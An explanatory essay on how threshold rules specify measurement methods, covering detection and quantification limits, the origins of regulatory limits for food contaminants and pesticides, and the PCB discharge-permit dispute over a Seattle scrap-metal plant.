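# Fixed reference methods and best available methods in threshold rules

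## Threshold rules and the methods that measure compliance

A threshold rule attaches a consequence to a measured value. If the value is above a stated level (or, in some rules, below it), an inspector might reject a shipment or a sports body might suspend an athlete. Such rules govern contaminants in food, discharges into rivers and banned substances in sport. AI developers now also write them for their own models, requiring safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability.

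Arguments about a threshold rule tend to focus on the level, but the rule also needs a measurement clause, which specifies how to obtain the value. To find the amount of lead in a bottle of juice, a laboratory has to take a portion, prepare it, run it through an instrument and convert the instrument's signal into a concentration, and each step affects the result. Without a measurement clause, two competent laboratories could apply a limit of 0.05 mg of lead per kilogram to the same bottle and reach opposite verdicts.

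EU food law illustrates how much the measurement clause may have to settle. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007) governs checks for lead, cadmium, mercury and several other contaminants. An inspector sampling a load of loose grain weighing more than 500 kg takes at least ten portions from different places and combines them. From a fish of between one and six kilograms, the inspector cuts a slice out of the middle. The laboratory reports its result with a margin of uncertainty at about 95% confidence, and officials reject the lot only if the result exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt" after allowing for that margin. The measurement clause therefore lets some lots pass with readings above the printed limit. If the limit is 0.05 mg/kg, a lot with a result of 0.06 ± 0.02 passes even though the reading is 20% over, because the true content could be as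 low as 0.04, while a lot with a result of 0.08 ± 0.02 is rejected.

### The smallest amounts a method can report

Instruments give some signal even when the substance is absent. To find out how much, a laboratory runs blanks, which are samples known to contain none of the substance, and looks at how far the readings scatter. Two limits follow from that scatter. The limit of detection (LOD) is the smallest amount a method can distinguish from none. The limit of quantification (LOQ) is the smallest amount it can measure with stated reliability, and it usually lies above the LOD. The usual formulas are:

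LOD = mean blank signal + 3 × standard deviation of the blanks

LOQ = mean blank signal + 10 × standard deviation of the blanks

Suppose the blanks have a standard deviation of 0.1 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). The LOD is then 0.3 ng/mL above the blank and the LOQ is 1.0 ng/mL above it. A reading of 0.2 above the blank could be noise. At 0.6, the laboratory can report that the substance is present, but its estimate of the amount is poor. The teaching material of AgroParisTech, a French agronomy school, describes the zone between the two limits this way. The LOQ uses a factor of ten because, if the scatter stays the same at low levels, 0.1 is 10% of a reading of 1.0, which is tolerable precision, whereas it is a third of a reading of 0.3.

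The factor of three is more of a convention. In its *Compendium of Chemical Terminology* (1997), IUPAC, the international union that standardises chemical terms, lets the analyst choose the multiplier according to the confidence wanted. If the noise follows a bell curve, a blank reads more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 runs, so false alarms are rare. But a sample whose true content is exactly 0.3 will read below 0.3 half the time, and so be missed. A Royal Society of Chemistry technical brief therefore distinguishes the reading that justifies declaring a substance present from the lowest true content that a laboratory will reliably detect. If the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of each error, the first is 1.645 standard deviations above the blank and the second is twice that, 3.29. *Statistical characterization of multiple-reaction monitoring mass spectrometry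 (MRM-MS) assays for quantitative proteomics* also gives 3.29 and cites a 1968 paper by Currie for the reasoning.

Other authorities use other multipliers. *Guidance Document on the Estimation of LOD and LOQ for Measurements* (Wenzl, Haedrich and colleagues, 2016) sets out the practice that the EU's reference laboratories recommended for contaminants in food and feed. For a laboratory that has run ten blanks, it puts the LOD at 3.9 standard deviations, because ten blanks give only a rough estimate of the true scatter, and the LOQ at 3.3 times the LOD. The EU regulation then in force used 3 standard deviations for the LOD and either 6 or 10 for the LOQ. A 2019 amendment introduced definitions that refer to "reasonable statistical certainty" and contain no multiplier. For the blanks in the example, the various multipliers give an LOD from 0.30 to 0.39 ng/mL and an LOQ from 0.6 to about 1.3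 ng/mL. A rule that forbids "any detectable amount" without specifying a convention lets the laboratory choose one.

Wenzl and colleagues report that LODs and LOQs may also differ considerably between laboratories, depending on how well each laboratory works and how it designs the experiment. In dioxin analysis, one common way of calculating background noise can give a signal-to-noise ratio several times higher than another gives for the same trace. The limits also vary with the kind of food. The *Compendium of International Methods of Wine and Must Analysis*, published by the intergovernmental wine organisation OIV, accordingly ties the LOQ to the experimental conditions that the method describes. Because an LOD depends on both the method and the laboratory using it, a law that treats it as a property of the substance will lead to different results in different laboratories.

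### Three designs for the measurement clause

The most direct design is a designated method, where the rule names one test procedure and only that test's result counts for compliance. EU law requires the OIV's methods for measuring lead in wine. American discharge permits for PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, have long worked in a similar way.

A rule can instead rely on the best available method, meaning whichever test currently measures most sensitively or completely. Few rules are worded this way. The design tends to arise indirectly, when a rule bans a substance without setting a numerical limit. Wenzl and colleagues note that for prohibited substances, a result above the limit of detection (LOD) triggers immediate legal action. The LOD then acts as the limit, and a laboratory that buys a better instrument lowers it. Trace findings in athletes are the best-known cases.

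The remaining option is for the rule to set performance criteria and accept any test that meets them. Where EU law prescribes no particular method for a food contaminant, the European Commission's regulation lets laboratories select any validated method that meets its tables of requirements. The *Procedural Manual* of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN-sponsored body that sets international food standards, derives the requirements from the limit itself. For lead in fruit juice, with a limit of 0.05 mg/kg, a test qualifies on sensitivity if its LOD is no higher than 0.01 mg/kg and its LOQ no higher than 0.02 mg/kg. The EU Reference Laboratories' *Guidance Document on the Estimation of LOQ for Measurements* (2022) gives a similar rule of thumb, that the LOQ should be at most 0.2 to 0.5 times the legal limit. Laboratories need this margin because they must measure reliably around the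 limit, which they cannot do with a test whose LOQ is above it.

The choice can change whether a sample is found to comply, as a hypothetical example shows. A drink contains exactly 2.0 ng/mL of a contaminant, and the legal limit is 1.5 ng/mL. Laboratories have three tests available, each of which begins by extracting the contaminant. The oldest test extracts 60% of it, giving a reading of 1.2 ng/mL, and has an LOQ of 1.0 ng/mL. The intermediate test extracts 72% and has an LOQ of 0.5 ng/mL. The newest extracts 95% and has an LOQ of 0.1 ng/mL. Where performance criteria apply, they require an LOQ of at most 0.6 ng/mL and a recovery (the share of the substance that the test extracts and measures) of 70% to 110%. The example ignores measurement uncertainty and assumes that laboratories do not correct results for incomplete extraction.

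| Measurement clause | Test in use | Reading (ng/mL) | Verdict at a limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated method, naming the oldest test | Oldest | 1.2 | Complies |
| Best available method | Newest | 1.9 | Exceeds |
| Performance criteria | Middling | 1.44 | Complies |
| Performance criteria | Newest | 1.9 | Exceeds |

The drink is the same in every row. The oldest test fails both performance criteria, but the two tests that pass still give different verdicts, and a producer who knew this would send samples to the laboratory that uses the weaker of the two. Real criteria can be looser than these invented ones. For a limit of one microgram per kilogram, roughly 1 ng/mL in a watery drink, the Codex Alimentarius Commission accepts recoveries from 40% to 120%, so two acceptable tests could give figures that differ by a factor of three for the same food.

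The European Commission's regulation addresses this problem by requiring laboratories to correct results for recovery if the method includes an extraction step. Dividing each reading in the table by its test's recovery gives 2.0 every time, so the drink fails under every design. But the correction is only as accurate as the laboratory's estimate of its recovery. Laboratories commonly estimate recovery by adding a known amount of the substance to a sample and measuring how much comes back, and freshly added material can be easier to extract than material that has long been part of the food.

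### Detecting less and recovering more

A test can improve in two ways, and each affects a threshold rule differently.

The oldest test has a blank standard deviation of 0.1 ng/mL and a recovery of 60%. If engineers make the instrument less noisy, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the LOD drops from 0.3 to 0.03 and the LOQ from 1.0 to 0.1. The drink still reads 1.2, because the missing 40% stays in the sample and a less noisy detector does not extract it. If the instrument instead stays the same but chemists find a better solvent that raises recovery to 95%, the reading rises to 1.9 and the drink fails.

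The reverse is true for a nearly clean drink that contains 0.2 ng/mL. The oldest test gives a signal equivalent to 0.12 ng/mL, which is below the LOD of 0.3, so the laboratory reports that it found nothing. The better solvent raises the signal to 0.19, but this is still below the LOD and the report is the same. The quieter instrument has a lower LOD, so the laboratory reports a positive finding of 0.12.

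A gain in sensitivity changes the verdicts on traces but doesn't affect large readings, while a gain in recovery raises large readings. A ban on any detectable amount therefore gets stricter whenever instruments become more sensitive, even if the law stays the same. Greater sensitivity has little effect on a numerical limit set well above the LOQ. Wenzl and colleagues accept that a laboratory may not need to know its LOD and LOQ precisely when it checks compliance with limits that exceed them. Better recovery does tighten a numerical limit, unless laboratories already correct for recovery accurately.

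When a limit applies to a sum, a more sensitive method can lower the reported value. For dioxins, laboratories add up the amounts of many related compounds, each weighted by its toxicity. Under the EU's upper bound concept, they count any compound below the limit of quantification (LOQ) as if it were present at the LOQ. If ten such compounds, each with a weight of 1, are all absent from a food, the reported total is 1.0 when the LOQ for each is 0.1, but 0.1 when the LOQ is 0.01. A food that fails when tested with a less sensitive method may therefore pass with a more sensitive one.

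### Stability and fidelity

Two aims influence the choice of design. One is stability, which means that the same conduct gets the same verdict next year and in another laboratory. The other is fidelity, which means that the verdict reflects the risk the rule exists to control.

A designated method is good for stability. The maker of the invented drink can test it in advance with the named procedure and, if the recipe stays the same, should get about the same result next year. But if the limit of 1.5 refers to the true content, a drink one third over the limit passes year after year. The best available method would detect the excess, but it would also fail a producer who passed last year and has changed nothing since. Because laboratories differ so much in what they can detect, the outcome for a trace may also depend on which laboratory receives the sample. Performance criteria exclude the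 worst tests and allow better ones without an amendment to the law, but their stability depends heavily on how tightly they are drawn.

The newest test does not always give the most faithful result. A trace that only the latest instrument can find may carry no risk worth acting on. Even for large amounts, a more complete measurement can give a less faithful result. Suppose the toxicologists who proposed the limit of 1.5 had measured people's exposure with the oldest test, which recovers 60%. Harm would then begin at a reading of 1.5 on that test, which corresponds to a true content of 2.5. The drink, at 2.0, would be safe, and passing it on the oldest test would be correct. The drink would fail on the newest test, though that test measures it more accurately, because a nearly complete measurement would be compared with a limit based on an incomplete one.

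Anyone who writes or judges a measurement clause therefore has to start with what the number means, including which test produced the evidence behind it. Until that is clear, nobody can tell which of two readings of the number is faithful. The next step is to choose among a designated method, the best available method and performance criteria. The clause then needs a plan for changes of method, because better tests will appear while the rule is in force. Some will recover more of the substance being measured, while others will only detect smaller amounts of it. The last step is to weigh how much harm a false finding and a missed risk would each do, and how often the chosen design will produce each error.

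## Establishing what the number in the rule stands for

The numbers in threshold rules have three main origins. Some come from evidence about harm. Toxicologists estimate a dose that people or animals can tolerate, and regulators convert it into a concentration. Others stand in for zero, because lawmakers wanted to allow none of a substance but needed a figure that laboratories could check. The rest are limits on method-defined quantities, which have no value apart from the procedure used to measure them. A better test affects each kind of number differently.

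Rules seldom state where their numbers come from. In *Regulatory Limits for Pesticide Residues in Water*, a technical report for IUPAC, Hamilton, Ambrus and colleagues (2003) compared the limits of eight authorities and urged all of them to publish the reasoning behind each limit. They also described limits based on field trials, which show how much residue remains when farmers follow good practice. For the measurement clause, these limits resemble limits derived from harm, because neither kind depends on what a laboratory can detect.

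### Numbers derived from harm

For a substance with a safe dose, regulators start from the highest dose that had no observed effect on test animals. They divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to get the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can take in every day for life. The World Health Organization (WHO) then assumes a 60 kg adult who drinks two litres of water a day, and it usually allots 10% of the ADI to water because people also take in pesticides from food:

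guideline value = ADI × body weight × share allotted to water ÷ daily water consumption

Suppose the no-effect dose is 1 mg per kilogram per day. The ADI is 0.01 mg/kg, or 0.6 mg a day for the 60 kg adult. A tenth of that, 0.06 mg, spread over two litres gives 0.03 mg/L, or 30 micrograms per litre (µg/L). For persistent pesticides that are common in food, such as DDT, WHO allots only 1% to water, and the same calculation gives 3 µg/L.

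With carcinogens, regulators often assume that no dose is entirely safe and choose a level of risk to accept. The American formula, as Hamilton and colleagues give it, is:

concentration = (body weight × accepted lifetime risk) ÷ (daily water consumption × cancer potency)

Cancer potency is the extra lifetime risk for each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists extrapolate it from the effects of higher doses. For a potency of 1, a 70 kg adult and an accepted risk of one in a million, the resulting concentration is 0.000035 mg/L, or 35 nanograms per litre (ng/L).

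A criterion for a river also has to account for the fish people eat, because some chemicals build up in fish tissue. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed that an adult eats 6.5 grams of fish a day. If the concentration in the fish is 30,000 times that in the water, those 6.5 grams contain as much of the chemical as 195 litres of river water. The adult's total intake is then equivalent to drinking 197 litres a day instead of two, which lowers the criterion from 35 ng/L to about 0.36 ng/L.

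This calculation does not take into account what laboratories can measure, so the result can fall below the limit of detection (LOD). If the permitted test has a limit of quantification (LOQ) of 50 ng/L, water with 100 times the criterion still gives no quantifiable reading. The American criterion for PCBs has this problem, and toxaphene, an insecticide, had it too in the figures that Hamilton and colleagues collected. EPA linked 3 µg/L of toxaphene in drinking water to a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000, which by the formula puts the one-in-a-million level at 0.03 µg/L. However, EPA required drinking-water laboratories to detect concentrations only down to 1 µg/L. The criterion for protecting freshwater life from long-term exposure was 0.0002 µg/L, one five-thousandth of that detection limit.

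Harm-derived numbers still depend a good deal on judgement. For the herbicide simazine, WHO arrived at 2 µg/L, Japan at 3, the United States at 4, Canada at 10 (as an interim value) and Australia at 20. Hamilton and colleagues point out that countries may use different ADIs and that the share of each allotted to water is arbitrary. The river calculation also assumes that all of the contaminant in a fish came from the water, when some may have come from the fish's food or from sediment.

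Some of these assumptions must also appear in the measurement clause. Part of the pesticide in a river clings to particles, so filtering a sample lowers the reading. Hamilton and colleagues found that EPA's river criteria do not specify whether the water should be filtered, whereas Canada's guidelines for aquatic life apply to the total in an unfiltered sample. A laboratory that filtered a sample before comparing it with the Canadian guideline would measure the wrong quantity, however good its instrument.

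Where the harm-derived number is below the LOQ, Hamilton and colleagues want chemists to develop tests that can quantify it. Until then, they advise against setting any enforceable limit below the LOQ of a practical test. That protects people from unreliable verdicts, but a limit raised to the LOQ no longer represents the accepted risk. An authority can keep track of that risk by publishing the harm-derived number beside the enforceable one.

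### Numbers that stand in for zero

In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, set a maximum of 0.1 µg/L in drinking water for any single pesticide, whatever its toxicity. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, says this figure was the "analytical zero" of the time and that legislators wanted no pesticides in drinking water. It infers that intention from the figure, which is weaker evidence than a statement by the drafters.

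Other texts make the account plausible. A year earlier, a directive of what is now the European Union had set reference methods for testing surface water used to make drinking water. It defined the limit of detection as "the minimum value of the parameter examined which it is possible to detect", so legislators were certainly thinking about what laboratories could detect. The European Union also applies 0.1 µg/L to pesticides in groundwater, and an official description calls this figure "not a health-based, but a general precautionary limit value".

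Detection methods then improved, but the limit stayed at 0.1 µg/L. A 1998 directive kept it and extended it to the relevant breakdown products of pesticides. ELGA LabWater, a supplier of laboratory water systems, gives the same figure for the 2020 directive. The analytical zero had already fallen by the time Hamilton and colleagues wrote. Australia set guideline values at about the analytical limit for pesticides it had not approved for use in water catchments, and its value for chlordane, an old insecticide, was 0.01 µg/L, a tenth of the directives' limit.

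The figure has persisted partly because it is written into the directives, so only an amendment can change it. Japan instead set an environmental standard of "not detectable" for parathion and several related insecticides. A standard of this kind tightens as tests improve, unless another provision names the test. European legislators may also have been reluctant to amend the figure in either direction. Lowering it would have put some suppliers in breach even though their water had not changed, and replacing it with health-based values would have allowed more of many pesticides.

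The objection to a uniform figure is that pesticides differ enormously in toxicity. WHO's guideline values ranged from 0.03 µg/L for aldrin and dieldrin to 300 µg/L for the herbicide bentazone. By that measure, 0.1 µg/L is about three times too lenient for aldrin and 3,000 times stricter than necessary for bentazone. The EU has set a stricter limit of 0.03 µg/L, matching WHO's values, for aldrin, dieldrin, heptachlor and heptachlor epoxide. Its list therefore now mixes limits based on harm with limits that stand in for zero.

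Strict limits can also cause harm. Hamilton and colleagues describe water suppliers who treated raw water with ozone to get pesticides below 0.1 µg/L. The ozone produced bromate, a carcinogen that damages DNA, so in meeting the pesticide limit the suppliers may have added a worse contaminant. Hamilton and colleagues also worry that an arbitrary limit diverts money to harmless residues while more dangerous substances that are not pesticides get less attention.

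The case for the uniform figure is mostly practical. Regulators can apply it to a new pesticide, or to a breakdown product that nobody has studied, without waiting for toxicity data. WHO left such breakdown products out of its guideline values because so little was known about them. A low figure also discourages pollution that a health-based one would allow. If the only limit for bentazone were 300 µg/L, contamination of a water supply could rise a long way before anyone had to act.

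These arguments support the figure as a limit on contamination, but it doesn't measure danger, and people who hear that their water exceeds it will probably assume it does. Australia addressed this by publishing two numbers. For the insecticide endosulfan, the guideline value was 0.05 µg/L and the health value 30 µg/L. From a reading of 1 µg/L, the authorities could tell that pesticide was getting into the supply, but at well below the level of concern for health. This seems better than using one number for both purposes.

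American drinking water law also uses two numbers. EPA sets an unenforceable health goal, which is zero for known or probable carcinogens, and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) sets a goal of zero and a limit of 4.0 ng/L each for PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. Morgan Lewis' *EPA finalizes new enforceable national drinking water regulation* (2024) notes that this limit equals the practical quantitation level. JD Supra explains that level as the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure with high certainty, so it is in effect an LOQ for laboratories in general. JD Supra adds that 4.0 ng/L is thought to be the lowest level that water systems can feasibly achieve.

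The European pesticide limit is 100 ng/L, 25 times higher than the American limit of 4.0 ng/L, though both reflect what laboratories could do when regulators chose them. The American limit is easier to interpret because it is paired with a goal of zero, so readers who see both are unlikely to mistake 4.0 ng/L for a safe dose. The goal also gives EPA a reason to consider a lower limit if laboratories become able to quantify 1 ng/L.

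The American rule also uses readings below 4.0 ng/L to decide how often a water system must test. A system can test less often if its results stay below 2.0 ng/L, half the limit. The Association of State Drinking Water Administrators' *EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2024) states that laboratories' actual readings count for this purpose even when they are below the quantitation level. A reading of 2.5 ng/L is therefore too uncertain to support a finding of violation but can keep a system on the full testing schedule. This is reasonable because a mistake would only lead to some extra tests.

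The limits for PFOA and PFOS were still law in late 2026, with compliance due in April 2029. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the limits at 4.0 ng/L but let water systems request two more years, until 2031. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026) reports that systems with the extension would have to take short-term measures to reduce exposure if they found 12 ng/L or more. EPA also proposed to rescind the limits for three other chemicals in the same family, PFAS, and for certain mixtures. It had finalised neither proposal by 21 November 2026, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026).

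A court could still strike the limits down. Water utilities and industry groups have challenged the 2024 rule, and a federal appeals court heard their case on 18 September 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* predicts that the limits for PFOA and PFOS will survive.

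### Quantities that the method defines

The amount of lead in juice or PFOA in water doesn't depend on the test used, so two different lead tests measure the same quantity, accurately or not. Some other regulated quantities are defined by the test method itself. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sorts test methods into four types to separate these two kinds of quantity. The table follows its *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*. A "provision" here is one requirement for one food, such as the maximum moisture in milk powder.

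| Type | Name | What puts a method in this type | Number allowed for one provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Defining | The value can only be arrived at through this method | One, with no Type II or III beside it |
| II | Reference | Codex designates it for disputes and calibration where no Type I method applies | One |
| III | Alternative approved | It meets the Codex criteria for inspection and regulatory use | Several, but only alongside a Type II |
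| IV | Tentative | It is traditional or recently introduced and lacks enough validation data | Several |

Codex can allow several Type III methods for the same provision because they measure the same quantity. It gives two different titrations for chloride as examples, and it expects such methods to lead to the same decision on whether a food complies. The result of a Type I method has no independent value to be compared with, so the Codex performance criteria do not apply to Type I methods, as FAO explains.

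Loss on drying is one of the Codex examples of a Type I method. A laboratory weighs a sample, heats it at a set temperature for a set time, and weighs it again. Suppose 10.00 g of a powder weighs 9.60 g after two hours at 102 °C, a loss of 4.0%. At 130 °C the same powder might lose 5.5%, because more of the tightly bound water escapes, along with other volatile substances. A chemical test specific to water might give 4.6%. If the rule limits loss on drying at 102 °C to 4.5%, the powder complies. The chemical test measures water better, but its 4.6% result is not evidence of a violation because the rule does not limit water content itself.

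Dietary fibre is a similar case, with more money at stake. The term covers carbohydrates that the human small intestine does not digest. The standard method from the 1980s digests the food with enzymes and adds alcohol, which makes the longer carbohydrate chains drop out of solution. The laboratory filters and weighs them, then subtracts the protein and ash in the residue. Shorter chains stay dissolved in the alcohol, so the method misses them. A method published in 2009 measures them separately. It also digests the food more gently, so more of the starch that resists human enzymes remains.

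In the EU, a food must contain at least 3 g of fibre per 100 g before its maker may call it a source of fibre. If a biscuit measures 2.6 g by the older method and 3.3 g by the newer one, switching to the newer method would let its maker call the same biscuit a source of fibre.

The newer method improves recovery, as a better test for a contaminant would, only if the short chains it adds count as fibre. The Codex definition leaves that decision to national authorities for chains of three to nine sugar units. The larger figure is also not necessarily more useful for health. Much of the research linking fibre to health relied on older methods, so a recommended intake of 25 g a day based on it may correspond to a higher figure by the newer method. A lawmaker who changes the method in effect redefines fibre and should reconsider the 3 g threshold as well.

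Freezing the method preserves the meaning of a method-defined number, but the number may stop serving its purpose. Codex lists the Kjeldahl test for nitrogen as Type I, and food laboratories use its result to estimate protein. In 2008 investigators in China found that suppliers had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. Melamine is not a protein, but it raised the nitrogen reading, so the milk passed as rich in protein. The melamine made many infants ill. The test had measured nitrogen correctly, but inspectors needed a separate test to detect melamine.

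### Asking what perfect detection would change

You can usually identify the origin of a number in a rule by asking whether the authority would have a reason to change it if any laboratory could cheaply measure the exact amount of any substance.

If the number was based on harm, a better test would not change it. Toxaphene would be as dangerous as before, and the only difference would be that laboratories could check the level at which the risk is one in a million. A measurement clause for such a number should allow better tests, provided that someone first checks how the original researchers measured exposure.

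If the number was set at the lowest level laboratories could detect, a more sensitive method would remove the original reason for it. The rule's author has to decide in advance whether the number should then fall or stay where it is as a policy choice. If the rule leaves this open, instrument makers may in effect decide it.

For a method-defined quantity the question has no clear meaning, since there is no amount independent of the method for a perfect instrument to measure. The rule has to specify the procedure, including the temperature and time if those affect the result.

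| Number | Effect of perfect detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Toxaphene in drinking water, 0.03 µg/L for a one-in-a-million risk | None on the number; laboratories could finally check it | Harm |
| EU limit for a pesticide, 0.1 µg/L | Its original reason disappears, but the figure stays until legislators amend it | Stand-in for zero |
| Japan's "not detectable" for parathion | The limit falls to zero without an amendment | Stand-in for zero |
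| US limit for PFOA, 4.0 ng/L | The goal stays at zero; EPA would have to defend the limit on treatment and cost alone | Stand-in for zero, beside a harm-derived goal |
| Loss on drying, 4.5% at 102 °C | None, because the procedure defines the quantity | Method |

When an authority has not published its reasons for a limit, other evidence can help show what the number stands for. The limit probably began as a stand-in for zero if it equals the LOQ from the year it was adopted, or if the same figure covers substances of very different toxicity. If nobody can explain the measured quantity without describing the test, the method defines that quantity.

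The reason for keeping a number may also differ from the reason for choosing it. According to PAN Europe, the European pesticide limit of 0.1 µg/L was originally set as close to zero as laboratories could measure. It now serves as a precautionary limit well above what they can detect. A measurement clause written today should fit that current purpose, for which a test that can detect a thousandth of the limit adds nothing.

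## Naming a single method: PCB discharge permits and other designated tests

American permits for PCBs in wastewater set a limit based on evidence of harm, but the only test that counts for compliance cannot measure concentrations close to that limit. This is the opposite of the problem with the European pesticide limit. A long dispute over a Seattle scrap-metal plant brought out the arguments for and against keeping such a test. Designated methods for milk protein and for a drug given to pigs also became poorly suited to their purpose, but in other ways.

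### How American discharge permits designate tests

Under the Clean Water Act, a business that discharges pollutants from a pipe or drain into American waters needs a permit. The permit sets limits for particular pollutants and requires the business to test its discharge and report the results. EPA oversees the system and has delegated permitting in Washington State to the state's Department of Ecology (Ecology).

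The tests come from a list of hundreds of procedures that EPA keeps in the federal regulations, at 40 CFR Part 136. EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule 22* (2025), a proposal for the 24th update since 1973, explains that a pollutant often has several approved tests and that the permit holder may choose among them. To add a test, EPA publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. Before proposing its own new tests in the 2025 document, EPA had several laboratories run each one on many types of wastewater, and it used the results to set quality-control criteria.

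A discharger with a choice of tests has a reason to pick the one least likely to detect the pollutant. EPA addressed this in 2014 by requiring "sufficiently sensitive" tests. The rule judges a test by its minimum level, which is roughly its limit of quantification (LOQ). The Washington Court of Appeals' *Puget Soundkeeper Alliance v. State of Washington, Department of Ecology* (2017) explains that a test qualifies if its minimum level is at or below the permit limit, or is the lowest among the Part 136 tests for that pollutant.

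Suppose a permit limits a pollutant to 1 µg/L, and Part 136 lists two tests, with minimum levels of 5 and 2 µg/L. Neither reaches the limit, so the discharger must use the more sensitive one. A discharge of 1.8 µg/L would then exceed the limit, but the test couldn't measure it reliably. An unlisted test with a minimum level of 0.1 µg/L could, but permit writers compare only the listed tests. If EPA has listed just one test for a pollutant, that test is sufficiently sensitive by definition, however insensitive it is. Method 608 was the only listed test for PCBs, so in practice it was a designated method.

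### The Seattle Iron and Metals permit

Seattle Iron and Metals shreds cars and recycles the metal beside the Lower Duwamish Waterway, a 5.5-mile stretch of river that flows into Elliott Bay. A century of industry has contaminated the waterway so heavily that EPA has made it a cleanup site, and the state health department warns people against eating seafood caught there. PCBs are a particular concern because they last for decades and build up in fish, even though the United States banned them in the 1970s. The state's PCB criterion for protecting human health was only 0.00017 µg/L.

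The plant has two outfalls. One carries treated wastewater and some stormwater, and the other carries untreated runoff from roofs and parking lots. In September 2013, Ecology issued a new permit that limited PCBs to 0.0089 µg/L at the treated outfall, about 52 times the health criterion, reasoning that the waterway would dilute the discharge. The limit for the runoff was 0.25 µg/L, which was simply the limit of detection (LOD) of Method 608.

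Ecology had first required Method 8082A at the treated outfall because it thought it needed to detect lower levels than Method 608 could. It later decided that it could not use Method 8082A in a permit because EPA had not listed it. In August 2014 it substituted Method 608, although nobody had found anything wrong with the more sensitive test.

Puget Soundkeeper Alliance, an environmental group, challenged the permit before the state's Pollution Control Hearings Board, which held a four-day hearing in March 2015. The group wanted the permit to require Method 1668C, which EPA had developed and published for Clean Water Act programmes but never added to Part 136. The concentrations at issue differed greatly.

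| Level | µg/L | Multiple of the health criterion |
|---|---|---|
| LOQ of Method 1668C, at its best | 0.000022 | 0.13 |
| Health criterion | 0.00017 | 1 |
| 2013 limit, treated outfall | 0.0089 | 52 |
| 2013 limit, runoff, and LOD of Method 608 | 0.25 | 1,470 |
| LOQ of Method 608 | 0.5 | 2,940 |

The figure for Method 1668C somewhat overstates the method's sensitivity. PCBs are a family of 209 related compounds, called congeners. Method 1668C measures them individually, and its LOQ may vary from one to another. If all 209 were each present at just under 0.000022 µg/L, the total would be about 0.0046 µg/L, or 27 times the criterion. So even this test could not always prove that a discharge complied, though it could reveal many violations that Method 608 would miss.

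The board tightened the limits but kept the test. It found that the waterway was already saturated with PCBs, so Ecology could not rely on dilution, and that nothing justified a looser limit for the runoff. Both outfalls would then presumably have to meet 0.00017 µg/L, a limit 52 times stricter than before at one outfall and 1,470 times stricter at the other. But because the test was the same, the laboratory would still report a sample containing 0.1 µg/L, nearly 600 times the criterion, as a non-detect.

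The Washington Court of Appeals upheld Ecology's choice of Method 608 in February 2017. A state regulation allowed tests from Part 136, "superseding methods published", and other tests that Ecology approved with EPA's agreement. Soundkeeper argued that Method 1668C superseded Method 608 because it was much better. The court found the word "superseding" ambiguous and deferred to Ecology, which took it to cover only new versions of tests already listed in Part 136.

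In the same decision, the court struck down the plant's limits for copper and zinc in the runoff. The copper limit was 14 µg/L, 2.9 times the water quality standard of 4.8 µg/L, so it was unlawful because it would have allowed discharges well above the standard. Yet the court accepted a PCB test that could not quantify concentrations below 2,900 times the PCB standard. It checked the permit's numeric limits against the standards much more strictly than it checked the measurement clause.

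### The Supreme Court's ruling and the dissent

Soundkeeper appealed the choice of test. A Washington statute requires permits to include "all known, available, and reasonable methods" of controlling toxic substances, and it forbids discharges that would violate any water quality standard. In August 2018, the Washington Supreme Court held in *Puget Soundkeeper Alliance v. State of Washington, Department of Ecology* that the statute did not oblige Ecology to use a more sensitive test that EPA had not approved. The majority accepted that both tests were known and appeared to be available, so the deciding question was whether Ecology had acted reasonably in choosing Method 608.

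Ecology's main reason for not using Method 1668C to enforce the limit was background contamination. The method is sensitive enough to detect the PCBs present in ordinary air and sometimes in sample containers. Ecology told the court that it could not tell whether PCBs detected this way came from the plant, the container or the air. Any company facing a penalty could raise this in its defence, so in Ecology's view the more sensitive method would have left it unable to enforce the limit at all.

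The majority also relied on the process for listing tests. EPA had proposed to list Method 1668C, but in 2012 it deferred a decision after mixed comments about feasibility and cost, and it had still not approved the test in 2017. The process is partly meant to establish that different laboratories get similar results from the same procedure. It also gives dischargers fair notice of which test counts and a chance to object to a new one before anybody uses it to fine them.

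The majority went further than its evidence when it called Method 1668C "unreliable". EPA had said only that it was still considering the comments. In the passage that the Washington Court of Appeals quotes, EPA said it knew that some states were using the test in their regulatory programmes "with good success", and that the deferral did not negate the test's merits.

Ecology also argued that setting limits below what tests can measure encourages laboratories to develop better tests. This argument would be more convincing if permits adopted better tests once they were available, but the permit excluded Method 1668C even though it could already measure PCBs in the range of the health criterion.

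The majority also pointed out that monitoring is only one way to control pollution. A permit can require a plant to install and maintain treatment equipment, which prevents a discharge instead of recording it afterwards. That is sensible when the outcome is hard to measure, but someone still has to check whether the equipment reduces PCBs to 0.00017 µg/L, and Method 608 cannot measure concentrations that low.

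Justice González dissented, calling the result "de jure prohibition and de facto permission to pollute with PCBs". He agreed that Method 1668C had not superseded Method 608 and that Ecology needed EPA's approval to use it. But state law required the permit to ensure compliance with the water quality standard, and he argued that a permit relying on Method 608 could not do so. Nobody in Washington has a right to pollute, so in his view the applicant must show that its discharge will meet the standard, which it cannot do with a test that cannot measure the discharge.

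González didn't want to end discharge permits. Ecology could review the standard or ask EPA to approve a more sensitive test for the site. It had sought such approval before at a Boeing cleanup site, where it and Boeing wrote to EPA together and got an unlisted test approved in about 45 days. An Ecology representative had told the board that asking for blanket approval of Method 8082A along the Duwamish would be a good proposal. If Ecology made no such attempt and the listed test could not ensure compliance, González thought it should refuse the permit.

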